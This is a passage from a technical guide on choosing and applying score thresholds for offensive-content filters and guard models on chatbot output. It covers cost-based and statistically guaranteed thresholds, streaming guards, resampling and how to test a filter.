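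Two of the three parts of SEA-SafeguardBench are balanced in this way, but that doesn't fully explain the peaks near 0.1. With calibrated scores and a highest F1 of 0.8, the peak would have been at 0.4. The two guards' scores were probably too low for these texts. An operator shouldn't copy the threshold of 0.1 without testing it on their own traffic.

One rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate, or the height of the ROC curve above its diagonal. Prevalence doesn't affect the index, so a balanced test set and a sample of real traffic give the same threshold if the offensive and acceptable groups each have the same distribution of scores in both. But missing 1% of the offensive statements lowers the index as much as flagging 1% of the acceptable ones. If 2% of statements are offensive, there are 49 acceptable statements for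 each offensive one, so one miss lowers the index as much as 49 false positives. With calibrated scores, the rule therefore flags every statement with an above-average probability of being offensive, which here means above 2%.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026) compared the threshold chosen by Youden's index with a "pessimistic" threshold, the highest one that still caught every harmful text in their evaluation data. They trained toxicity classifiers based on three language models and fitted a statistical distribution to the activations that 10,000 harmful texts produced in each. They calculated how much of each distribution scored above each threshold. With Youden's index, the figure was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. With the pessimistic threshold, BERT's figure rose to 100%.

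Aiming for perfect recall lets a single harmful text with an unusually low score determine the threshold, and the filter then flags every acceptable text that scores higher. Even then, the filter may miss harmful texts it wasn't tested on. When Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the harmful activations, they found points inside the boxes that each classifier would accept, even at the pessimistic threshold. They couldn't turn those points back into prompts, so it isn't clear which real texts would get through.

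### A cap on false positives

Some operators first decide what share of harmless text they are willing to withhold. Suppose the limit is 1% and the operator has 1,000 harmless statements. The filter may flag at most ten of them, so the operator sorts the statements by score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score. This gives the highest recall possible within the limit.

The method requires no calibration and no offensive examples, which are hard to collect, but it doesn't account for how much offensive text the filter misses. In the example, a 5% limit gives a recall of 29%. The limit is also a share of acceptable statements, so even with a 1% limit, a service that sends a million harmless replies a day would withhold 10,000 of them.

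A threshold that keeps false flags within the limit on one kind of harmless text may not do so on another. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) describes a guard that reads the activations of Alibaba's Qwen language models as they process and generate text. One version flagged 0.24% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, but 7.43% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers treated both collections as benign, although some of the real conversations may have deserved a flag. An operator who chose the threshold using simple instructions would see many more flags than expected on real users' conversations.

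### Minimum expected cost

A more direct approach is to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a miss and p the probability that a statement is offensive. Flagging the statement is a mistake if it is acceptable, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Showing it is a mistake if it is offensive, so showing costs p × C_FN. The filter should flag the statement when flagging costs no more than showing:

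(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error.

This also explains the tie in the first table. The statements scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 have a 10% chance of being offensive, so if showing an offensive statement is nine times as bad as flagging an inoffensive one, flagging them is as bad, on average, as showing them.

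The formula applies to probabilities, so the operator must recalibrate the scores first. In the example, a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.3. If a scorer was calibrated on a collection that is half offensive but is used where only 2% of text is offensive, the same probability corresponds to a raw score of 0.84. With either scorer, a raw threshold of 0.1 would flag far too much text.

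An operator can also skip calibration by labeling a sample of real traffic and choosing the threshold with the lowest total error, weighted by how serious each type of error is. This works with any scorer, but the sample has to contain enough offensive statements to compare thresholds reliably.

Both methods treat all misses as equally harmful. If a vicious slur does 50 times as much harm as a wrongly withheld sentence and a mild insult does only twice as much, the threshold should be 0.02 for the slur and 0.33 for the insult. The filter can't choose between these thresholds from the probability of offense alone, so the operator also needs a measure of severity.

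### Who sets the costs

The company running the application usually chooses the penalty for each kind of error, but its users suffer most of the harm. They may read an insult the filter missed or get no answer to a harmless question. The company notices these errors mainly through complaints, bad publicity and lost customers. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for setting several thresholds at once, defines penalties from the provider's point of view. It gives refusals a high penalty partly because they may lead users to leave the service. By that measure, harm to users who stay and don't complain could count for very little.

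The seriousness of filtering errors also varies by setting. Google suggests that developers writing video game dialogue might allow more content rated as dangerous. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

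Operators who find it hard to say how much worse one error is than the other can work backward from a threshold they already use. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 implies that withholding a harmless sentence is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as showing an offensive one. An operator who thinks that showing an offensive sentence is worse should choose a threshold below 0.5.

Vendors can limit the operator's choices. Google's Gemini service blocks some content, such as content that endangers child safety, whatever settings the customer chooses. Laws and company policies can also limit the choice.

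### A threshold for each category

Many scorers produce several scores, such as one for threats and another for defamation. Lin and colleagues gave their guard 29 categories and set a threshold for each using held-out validation data. They also set separate thresholds for prompts and responses, and for text alone and text with images. The table shows the thresholds in the hate speech group for two versions of the guard. Both read activations from the language model Qwen3.5-9B, but one combines information from earlier tokens with a recurrent network and the other with moving averages.

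| Category | Recurrent, prompts | Recurrent, responses | Averages, prompts | Averages, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive curses | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Defamation | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Threats and intimidation | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cyberbullying | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The recurrent version of the guard flags a curse at a score of 0.74 in a user's message but at 0.26 in a response. For the other three categories, the threshold is higher for responses. The guard may give different ranges of scores to different kinds of text, so these differences don't necessarily mean that the developers consider one kind of content worse. Thresholds also don't carry over between models. For threats in responses, the recurrent version uses 0.51 and the other version uses 0.90.

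Across versions and categories, the thresholds range from 0.10 to 0.99. Many are exactly 0.10, which may be the lowest value the developers allowed. For prompts with images, 20 of the recurrent version's 29 thresholds are 0.10. Using a single threshold of 0.5 would therefore lead to very different decisions.

Having many thresholds creates two problems. Some categories are so rare that the validation data may include only a few examples, so a handful of labels can change the threshold a lot. False positives also add up, because the guard flags a text if any category's score reaches its threshold. If each of 29 categories wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable texts, the guard could wrongly flag up to 5.8% of them. An operator with an overall limit on false positives has to divide it among the categories.

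### Two thresholds with review between them

A filter that refers uncertain statements to people needs two thresholds, showing everything below the lower one and withholding everything above the higher one. If the reviewer is always right and each review costs C_R, review is the cheapest option when:

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

With costs of 1 for a false positive, 9 for a miss and 0.3 for a review, the filter should send statements for review when their probability of being offensive is between 0.03 and 0.70. In the example, these are the 350 statements with raw scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Reviewing them reduces the total cost from 398 to 228, including 105 for the reviews. The range narrows as reviews become more expensive, and reviews are never worthwhile above a cost of 0.9.

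Having people review more than a third of all statements would be impractical for most services, and a chatbot user won't wait several minutes for someone to approve a reply. Operators can have people check a sample afterward, or have a slower model do the review. Lin and colleagues tested the second option by sending everything their first guard model flagged to a second one that reasons before classifying. On a small set of prompts designed to get around safety training, and the responses to them, precision rose from 95.2% to 98.3%. Recall stayed at 95.2%, because the second guard didn't receive the texts the first one missed. The first guard flagged 0.215% of responses to ordinary instructions, and the second also flagged about a quarter of those.

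The difficult cases also have to score between the thresholds. Tasawong and colleagues labeled prompts and responses "sensitive" when their raters reached no clear majority, as could happen with criticism of Thailand's royal family. The three models they examined often scored these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so many would never reach a reviewer. Reviewers would disagree about these texts too, so the assumption that the reviewer is always right also fails for the texts that most need review.

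### The settings vendors offer

Commercial filters often let customers choose among a few levels instead of setting a numeric threshold. In Google's Gemini API, a developer can turn each category's filter off or set it to block few, some or most cases. "Block few" blocks content only when its probability of being unsafe is high, "block some" when it is medium or high, and "block most" when it is low, medium or high.

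Examples in Google's cloud documentation show roughly where these bands lie. A probability score of 0.23 counts as negligible, 0.72 as medium and 0.95 as high. For severity, 0.28 counts as low and 0.31 as medium. By default, the cloud API blocks a response if either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses only probability. The same setting can therefore block more text through the API than through the console.

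Cloud customers who want to set their own numerical threshold can use the "block none" option, which returns the scores without blocking anything, though Google restricts access to it. If they turn the filter off instead, they get no scores. Google doesn't update the filter for a model version it has already released but may change it for the next one, so customers need to check their thresholds again when they switch models.

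Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity, not by the probability that the filter is right. Microsoft's default of blocking medium severity and above therefore can't be converted into a ratio of the harm of missing offensive text to the harm of blocking acceptable text.

OpenGuardrails, an open-source system, scores text by the model's probability for "unsafe" relative to "safe." Customers can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it for each request. Wang and Li (2025) suggest that a bank might focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative writing service might turn off filtering of political content.

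The system's named settings are confusing. Wang and Li explain that higher sensitivity means acting on less certain signs of unsafe content, which requires a lower threshold. But they set "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.7. If these names refer to sensitivity, they are backward, and an administrator who chooses "high" for stricter filtering will get the most permissive setting. Users can avoid this mistake by checking the numeric threshold.

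Qwen3Guard writes its labels as text, but it can support adjustable thresholds because scores can be computed from the logits behind those labels, as Ovalle and colleagues did. Wang and Li's claim that it can't is true only if the labels are used alone.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold that worked well on a labeled sample may have done so partly by luck, especially if the operator tried many thresholds and kept the best. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin for this. The operator needs a calibration set, which is a labeled sample that played no part in training the scorer, and chooses a risk to limit. For a filter, the risk could be the share of all statements that are both offensive and shown. The operator then follows these steps:

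1. Choose a limit for the risk and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Calculate the risk on the calibration set at each threshold, starting with the lowest.
3. Add a margin for chance to get an upper confidence bound.
4. Stop when the bound exceeds the limit, and use the largest threshold that passed.

The search starts at the lowest threshold because raising it can only let more offensive text through. One simple margin is √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of statements and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 statements and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points.

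Suppose the limit is 7% in the running example. At a threshold of 0.4, the filter shows 27 offensive statements, a risk of 2.7%, and the bound is 6.6%. At 0.6, it shows 47, and the bound is 8.6%. The operator therefore chooses 0.4. With 10,000 statements and the same rates, the margin between the risk and the bound would shrink from 3.9 points to 1.2, and 0.6 would meet the limit. More labels reduce the uncertainty, which allows a higher threshold even with the same scorer.

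The 95% applies to the procedure as a whole. If many operators each drew their own calibration set, at most about one in 20 would get a threshold whose true risk exceeded the limit.

Chen and colleagues use this approach to limit the worst responses instead of the average. Their main measure, conditional value at risk, is the average score within the worst part of the distribution. Suppose ten responses have offensiveness scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.21, but the average of the worst two is 0.70. A limit on the overall average could allow a few very offensive responses if most were harmless.

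For each calibration prompt, the method generates several responses and keeps those with a machine score below the threshold. It then records the worst human rating among them, so the limit applies no matter which of the remaining responses the user sees. The upper bound is:

bound = estimated tail risk + z × σ / √n

Here σ estimates how much the result varies between prompts, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. After setting the threshold, the operator can have the model regenerate responses until one scores below it, which takes extra computation.

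To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the threshold and the rest to test it. The "human" scores came from Detoxify, not from people, and the machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased samples so that they would disagree with the original. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

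On the test prompts, the method kept the average score in the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases within the chosen limits. The model had to generate fewer responses when the machine scores were closer to the "human" ones. The experiment shows that the calculation works when one classifier's scores differ from another's. It doesn't show that people would find the remaining responses inoffensive, since real raters disagree with each other and may object to things that no version of Detoxify detects.

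The main method's guarantee is also only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as the calibration set grows. Chen and colleagues tested two alternatives whose guarantees hold for a calibration set of any size, but these set stricter thresholds and required generating more text. None of the methods requires the machine scores to be calibrated or even to agree with the human ratings. However, a worse scorer leads to a stricter threshold, and with a very poor one the model can hardly answer at all.

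### Setting several thresholds in order

A filter may also check for several problems and handle each one differently. In MultiRisk, the operator ranks the problems by priority, and the first score to exceed its threshold determines what happens. For example, a high score for unsafe content might lead to a refusal, and a high uncertainty score might add a warning before the answer. Each action has a cost and a budget, which is the highest average cost allowed for that action.

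Suppose each refusal carries a penalty of 1, and the average penalty from refusals can be at most 0.03 per prompt. In a calibration set of 1,000 prompts, the filter can then refuse at most 30, so the operator chooses the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Suppose a second score determines when the model generates a new answer, with a penalty of 0.2 each time and an average limit of 0.01 per prompt across the full set. The filter can then request new answers for at most 50 of the remaining prompts, and the operator chooses the second threshold the same way. Setting the thresholds one at a time avoids searching through every combination.

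The simpler version of the method uses these counts directly and offers no guarantee. The full version adjusts the counts so that the average loss from each action on new data stays within its limit. Joshi and colleagues tested both versions on a public safety dataset with two safety limits and one uncertainty limit, using scores from a language model and from a measure of how predictable the text was. The losses were close to their limits.

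Budgets like these limit how often the filter intervenes, but not how much offensive text gets through. The method is designed to minimize the harm from answers it leaves unchanged while staying within the budgets, but that harm could still be high. An operator who needs a firm limit on offensive text should apply the guarantee to misses, as in the earlier example.

### When no threshold meets the target

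Some targets are impossible to meet without withholding a lot of text. Suppose an operator wants at most a share α of the *shown* statements to be offensive, and the share before filtering is μ. Even if the filter withheld only offensive statements, it would have to withhold at least this share of all statements:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the running example, μ is 12.2%. To reduce the offensive share of shown statements to 2%, a perfect scorer would have to withhold 10.4% of all statements. The example's scorer needs a threshold of 0.2, which withholds 40%, because it gives many acceptable statements higher scores than offensive ones. No threshold in the table achieves a target of 1% except 0, which withholds everything, because 2% of even the lowest-scoring group is offensive. A better scorer or a less offensive model would help, but a larger calibration set wouldn't.

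In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses this formula to check whether a target is realistic before choosing a threshold. Kotte tested six language models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text, not on offensive language. Out of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the simplest margin certified a threshold in 51 cases at targets below 20%. A margin that accounts for how much the errors vary raised this to 72, and a method based on sequential betting raised it to 80, but most of the failures remained. On one set of questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so reaching a 10% error rate would have required withholding at least 78% of the answers.

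The guarantees also assume that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. New kinds of users, a new chatbot or people trying to evade the filter can break this assumption. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset by applying them to another. In 16 of these transfers, the error rate before filtering was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of them. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as it received feedback also missed the target in 14 of the 16, at every adjustment speed tested, although it worked much better when the data changed gradually.

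Kotte also tested a monitor that received a correctness label for every answer, including the withheld ones. It did not certify a threshold on any of the 16 transfers. The equivalent for an offensiveness filter would be to keep labeling samples of both shown and withheld statements, so the operator can tell when a threshold no longer meets its target.

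## Applying the threshold to whole responses

A threshold applies to one statement at a time, but a chatbot's answer may contain twenty or more sentences. An operator therefore has to decide how much text to score at once, how to combine several scores into one decision, and what to show the user when the filter flags something.

### Sentences or whole responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 19 harmless sentences of travel advice and adds, "People from that village are too lazy to hold a job." If a classifier scores the whole response at once, its encoder turns all 20 sentences into one vector, and the advice may lower the score below the threshold. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this and identifies which sentence to remove.

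However, a sentence scored alone loses its context. The same remark would still score 0.78 in a response that attributes it to a former mayor and then explains why it is false. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective, which scored text in isolation, made this kind of mistake with replies that argued against hate. The opposite mistake occurs when a user makes the remark and the chatbot answers, "You're right about that," which is offensive only because of the user's message.

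In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied such replies using ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads with added replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3. For each thread, five people marked which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier comments. Reddit users agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to safe ones. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Most of the models' offensive replies insulted somebody directly, but often without swearing; only about 3% of DialoGPT's contained profanity.

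A classifier given the whole thread detected offensive replies with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for one given each comment alone. Context may not explain the difference, because the first classifier had also been pretrained on Reddit conversations, and its lead was larger on opening posts, which have no earlier comments (0.74 against 0.60).

Scoring very short units causes other errors. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human ratings for longer generated text. They also warn that cutting text after a fixed number of tokens can split a word and leave a rude fragment, such as "ass" from "assistant."

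A sensible compromise is to score one sentence at a time while giving the scorer the user's message and the response up to that point. Very long responses may still exceed the length a guard model can handle. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window from the start and another from the end, to catch insults placed after a long harmless opening. The two windows cover about twice the training length, so the guard doesn't score the middle of a response longer than that.

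### How false positives add up

If one flagged statement is enough to block a response, long responses are more likely to be blocked by mistake. Let f be the false positive rate per statement and n the number of statements, all acceptable. If errors on different statements are independent, the filter flags none of them with probability (1 − f)^n. The share of clean responses it blocks is therefore:

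share blocked = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a filter blocks a response if it flags any statement in it, and its errors are independent across statements. With a 1% false positive rate per statement, it blocks 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of clean responses that contain 20 statements. To block only 1% of these responses, the operator needs a false positive rate per statement of 1 − 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.05%.

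| Statements in the response | Clean responses blocked at 1% per statement | Rate per statement that blocks 1% of clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

Such strict limits lower recall. Even without reasoning, Chegini and colleagues' classifier lost about half its recall when the limit fell from 1% to 0.1%, and the limit needed here is even lower, at 0.05%.

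In practice, errors within a response are correlated because its statements share a topic and style. A filter would block only 1% of clean responses if it always flagged either all 20 statements in a response or none, and 20% if it never flagged more than one. Real filters usually block a share between 1% and the share that independent errors would produce.

When false flags cluster in certain responses, the filter blocks fewer clean responses overall, but it blocks some kinds far more often than others. Suppose 10% of clean responses discuss a sensitive subject, such as the history of a slur, and the filter wrongly flags 9.1% of their statements but only 0.1% of statements elsewhere. The average is still 1%. With 20 statements per response, the filter blocks about 10% of clean responses, compared with 18% if the errors were independent. It blocks 85% of the clean responses on the sensitive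 subject and only 2% of the others.

An operator can avoid estimating the correlation by using a simpler method, which is to collect clean responses, record the highest statement score in each and set the threshold so that only 1% of these scores reach it. The responses should have the same mix of lengths and topics as real traffic.

Repeated scoring also gives the filter more chances to catch a response that is offensive throughout. If the filter has an independent 60% chance of catching each insult, it catches at least one in a response with three insults 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a response with one.

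### Maximum, mean and count

Blocking a response for any flagged statement is the same as comparing its highest score with the threshold. An operator could also use the average score or count the flagged statements. These three invented responses have 20 sentences each:

| Sentence scores | Maximum | Mean | Sentences at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 at 0.05, one at 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1 |
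| 17 at 0.05, three at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 3 |
| 20 at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The response with one clear insult ranks highest by maximum score and lowest by mean score. The mean is a poor choice for a filter that should catch single insults, because adding harmless sentences to a response lowers its mean. But the mean takes every sentence's score into account, unlike the maximum. If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of offensive sentences, which is 6 for the last response and 1.9 for the first. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 on the maximum would still show the last response.

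Requiring two flagged statements to block a response greatly reduces false positives. With 20 independent statements and a 1% false positive rate, the filter would block 1.7% of clean responses instead of 18%. But it would also let through the first response in the table, which contains an insult.

Lenin and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their guard scores every token and flags the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. They rejected rules based on long runs or averages because such rules can't catch a harmful answer of only a few tokens. Benchmarks contain few such answers, so a rule that misses them all can still have a good overall F1.

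### Scoring text while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display their answers as they generate them. A filter that checks only the full response makes the user wait for it, and one that checks text after displaying it may act after the user has read it. Streaming guards score the text during generation. At each token, the guard receives the user's message and the response so far, and estimates the probability that this text is unsafe.

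A guard that scores a response while the model is still generating it has only the text written so far. After "People from that village are," the model might write "too lazy to hold a job" or "proud of their cheese." The guard can therefore stop a response that would have been harmless, or flag an insult only after the user has read it.

Holding back some text reduces the user's exposure to offensive passages but adds a delay. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and the application keeps the latest 40 hidden. The user waits an extra 0.8 seconds for the first words. If the guard reacts 60 tokens after an offensive passage begins, the user still sees the first 20. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each token before releasing it. This keeps the delay short, but the guard can't hold back words whose offense becomes clear only several words later.

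Training a streaming guard requires knowing where each unsafe response becomes unsafe. To find this point for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) cut responses off at each token and had several language models continue them. They marked a token as the start of unsafe content if about 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text up to that token as unsafe. The finished guard flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so that one stray score doesn't stop the response.

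Reading only part of the response reduced accuracy somewhat. On English responses, the largest streaming version had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.839 for the version that judges finished text. In 813 responses where people marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Detection was harder when a response included a reasoning model's thinking, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

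The streaming version also needs less computation than repeatedly running an ordinary guard. An ordinary guard that checks a 320-token response every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, processes 1,760 response tokens in total. The streaming guard processes each of the 320 tokens once.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. The application hides each sentence until the guard has approved it, while the chatbot writes the next one. In a simulation, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Running the checks in parallel added 36 milliseconds, provided each chunk took longer to write than to check.

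They compared guards on five benchmarks by checking the growing response after every sentence. The first two columns below average their results for each benchmark, and the last shows how well the guards judged finished responses.

| Guard | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point | F1 on finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 0.887 |
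| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 0.883 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 77.9% | 18.5% | 0.885 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 22.9% | 0.819 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 69.6% | 9.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 0.861 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% | 0.806 |

SentGuard, WildGuard and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged finished responses about equally well, but WildGuard and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged far more safe responses when they had to judge every partial version. These errors were most common on Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, where both models flagged about 45% of safe responses at some point. That benchmark includes reasoning text and resembles SentGuard's training data.

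Early detection can also be misleading because the second column counts sentences from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm. A guard could therefore score well by reacting to a suspicious prompt rather than to the answer. SentGuard probably didn't rely on the prompt alone, since it flagged only 4.5% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest, a benchmark with many harmless answers to harmful-sounding prompts.

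Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.836 for HaloGuard 2.0 on six English benchmarks, ahead of the best streaming Qwen3Guard at 0.810 and level with the best guards that read finished responses. It has 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than most of those guards. It takes about 24 milliseconds to check one new token in each of 64 simultaneous responses. The developers chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks, though choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the F1 only to 0.833. They used errors on these benchmarks to plan their second round of training data too, so the guard may do worse on unfamiliar text.

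*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are. This could stop an insult before the model writes it, but it may also block an answer because of words the model might never have written.

### What the user gets after a flag

The simplest action is to block the response, which leaves the user with no answer, or part of one if some text has already appeared. A canned reply such as "I can't help with that" is clearer and can't contain a new insult, but after a false positive it implies that a harmless request was unacceptable. Baheti and colleagues criticize chatbots that stop responding whenever they detect offensive input, and would prefer chatbots that can disagree with an offensive remark and continue the conversation.

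Rewriting preserves more of the answer. In the travel example, the application could delete the sentence about the village or ask the model to rephrase it. The application then has to score the new text in context, because deleting or changing one sentence can alter the meaning of the next.

With a streaming guard, the application can also have the model retry flagged text. Zhao and colleagues tested a method called CARE, which deletes the latest text after a flag and prompts the model to reconsider before it continues. The application held back 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, a larger Qwen model judged 47.5% of Qwen3-4B's responses safe without CARE and 85.7% with it. With WildGuard as the judge, the figures were 64.7% and 95.7%. The retries made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned before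 answering.

### Drawing another response

The application can also discard the whole response and have the model write another, repeating this until one scores below the threshold. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes response x to a given prompt, and let A be the acceptance probability, the chance that a response scores below the threshold. If x is acceptable to the filter, the user can receive it on the first draw with probability p(x), on the second with probability (1 − A)p(x), and so on. The total is:

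p(x) × [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = p(x) / A

The filter gives flagged responses a probability of zero, so the user receives a sample from the model's distribution, restricted to responses that score below the threshold. If one acceptable response was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterward.

If a fraction A of the responses to a prompt score below the threshold, the model writes 1/A responses on average to get an acceptable one. That is 1.05 responses when A is 95% and ten when A is 10%. With a limit of four responses, the model would still fail to produce an acceptable one 66% of the time when A is 10%, so the application also needs a fallback. Chen and colleagues point out that if the system is not allowed to decline to answer, the computation required can grow without limit as the permitted risk approaches zero.

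These formulas assume that the draws are independent. A chatbot that always picks the most likely next token would write the same rejected response every time.

Resampling doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. Insults that score below the threshold become slightly more likely, since their probabilities are also divided by A. Resampling also makes false positives harder to notice. If the scorer gives high scores to any answer containing the word "queer," the model will keep drawing until it produces one without the word, and the user won't know that the filter rejected a better answer.

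### Early filters that chose among several responses

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested a version of this filter on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated up to four continuations, stopping when a BERT classifier trained on public comments gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter returned the one with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues measured the toxicity of the results with the Perspective API.

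On Gehman and colleagues' test, with 25 continuations per prompt, the filter lowered the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 from 44% to 5%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 87% to 31%. Strictly filtering the training data as well brought these shares down to 1% and 8%.

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but by less than these figures. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. One, which described a beer with "a hint of spiciness," scored 0.90. Several other published examples contain words such as "spiciest" and "spiccato," whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and this probably explains their scores. Lowering the automatic score further might therefore have removed mostly harmless text.

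Texts about minorities were also flagged disproportionately often. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4% of those from the unfiltered model contained the word "gay," compared with 30% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The filtered model was also worse at predicting text about women and text in African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found similar damage from other methods of reducing toxicity.

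The output filter seemed to do less damage when judged by loss per token, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter can do harm with little effect on this measure. If the filter accepts any flagged text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than −ln(ε) / n. With ε at one in 100 million and a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.018, compared with a normal loss of about 2.4. A filter could therefore reject nearly every text about actresses and barely change the loss.

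*LaMDA* (2022) describes a dialogue model from Google that used a similar filter to choose its replies. The model wrote several candidates and then rated their safety and quality. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by quality and returned the best one. The ratings required processing only a few extra tokens, because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply. Unlike plain resampling, choosing the highest-rated candidate changes the relative probabilities of acceptable replies, favoring those with higher quality ratings.

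### Why guards still withhold harmless answers

Newer guards have more context than the scorers of 2021, but they can rely too heavily on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the label could usually be predicted from the prompt. As a result, the guard often flagged refusals and careful explanations as soon as they began.

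The developers first tried to reduce false positives by relabeling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false positive rate, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They then trained a copy of the guard on matched pairs, in which half of the unsafe responses started harmlessly, and averaged its weights with those of the original. False positives on the six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, which is still about 14% of the safe responses.

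HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses in WildGuardTest and 27% in Aegis 2.0. It also missed 30% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies blocking sensitive but harmless content as a major weakness of streaming guards. False-positive rates can be lower on ordinary conversations. *PGuard* reports that its versions flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of responses in two collections of benign text.

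Some of these errors come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of their guard, both false positives and misses. They attributed 67% to the guard, 19% to wrong labels and 18% to differences between the benchmark's policy and their own. Some mistakes had two causes.

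## Testing the filter and keeping it valid

An operator has to test the filter on the deployed chatbot's own output. A public benchmark isn't enough, because its texts come from other models and its labels may follow a different policy. The operator has to repeat the test when the scorer, the chatbot or the users change.

### Designing the test

A basic test has five steps:

1. Save a random sample of the chatbot's responses before the filter acts on them, so that the sample includes text the filter would withhold.
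2. Divide the sample at random into a fitting set and a test set. Keep each conversation whole, because its statements share wording and topics.
3. Use the fitting set to recalibrate the scores and choose the threshold, then freeze both.
4. Have several raters label the test set according to the written policy, without seeing the scores.
5. Calculate the false positive rate, recall and precision, each with a confidence interval.

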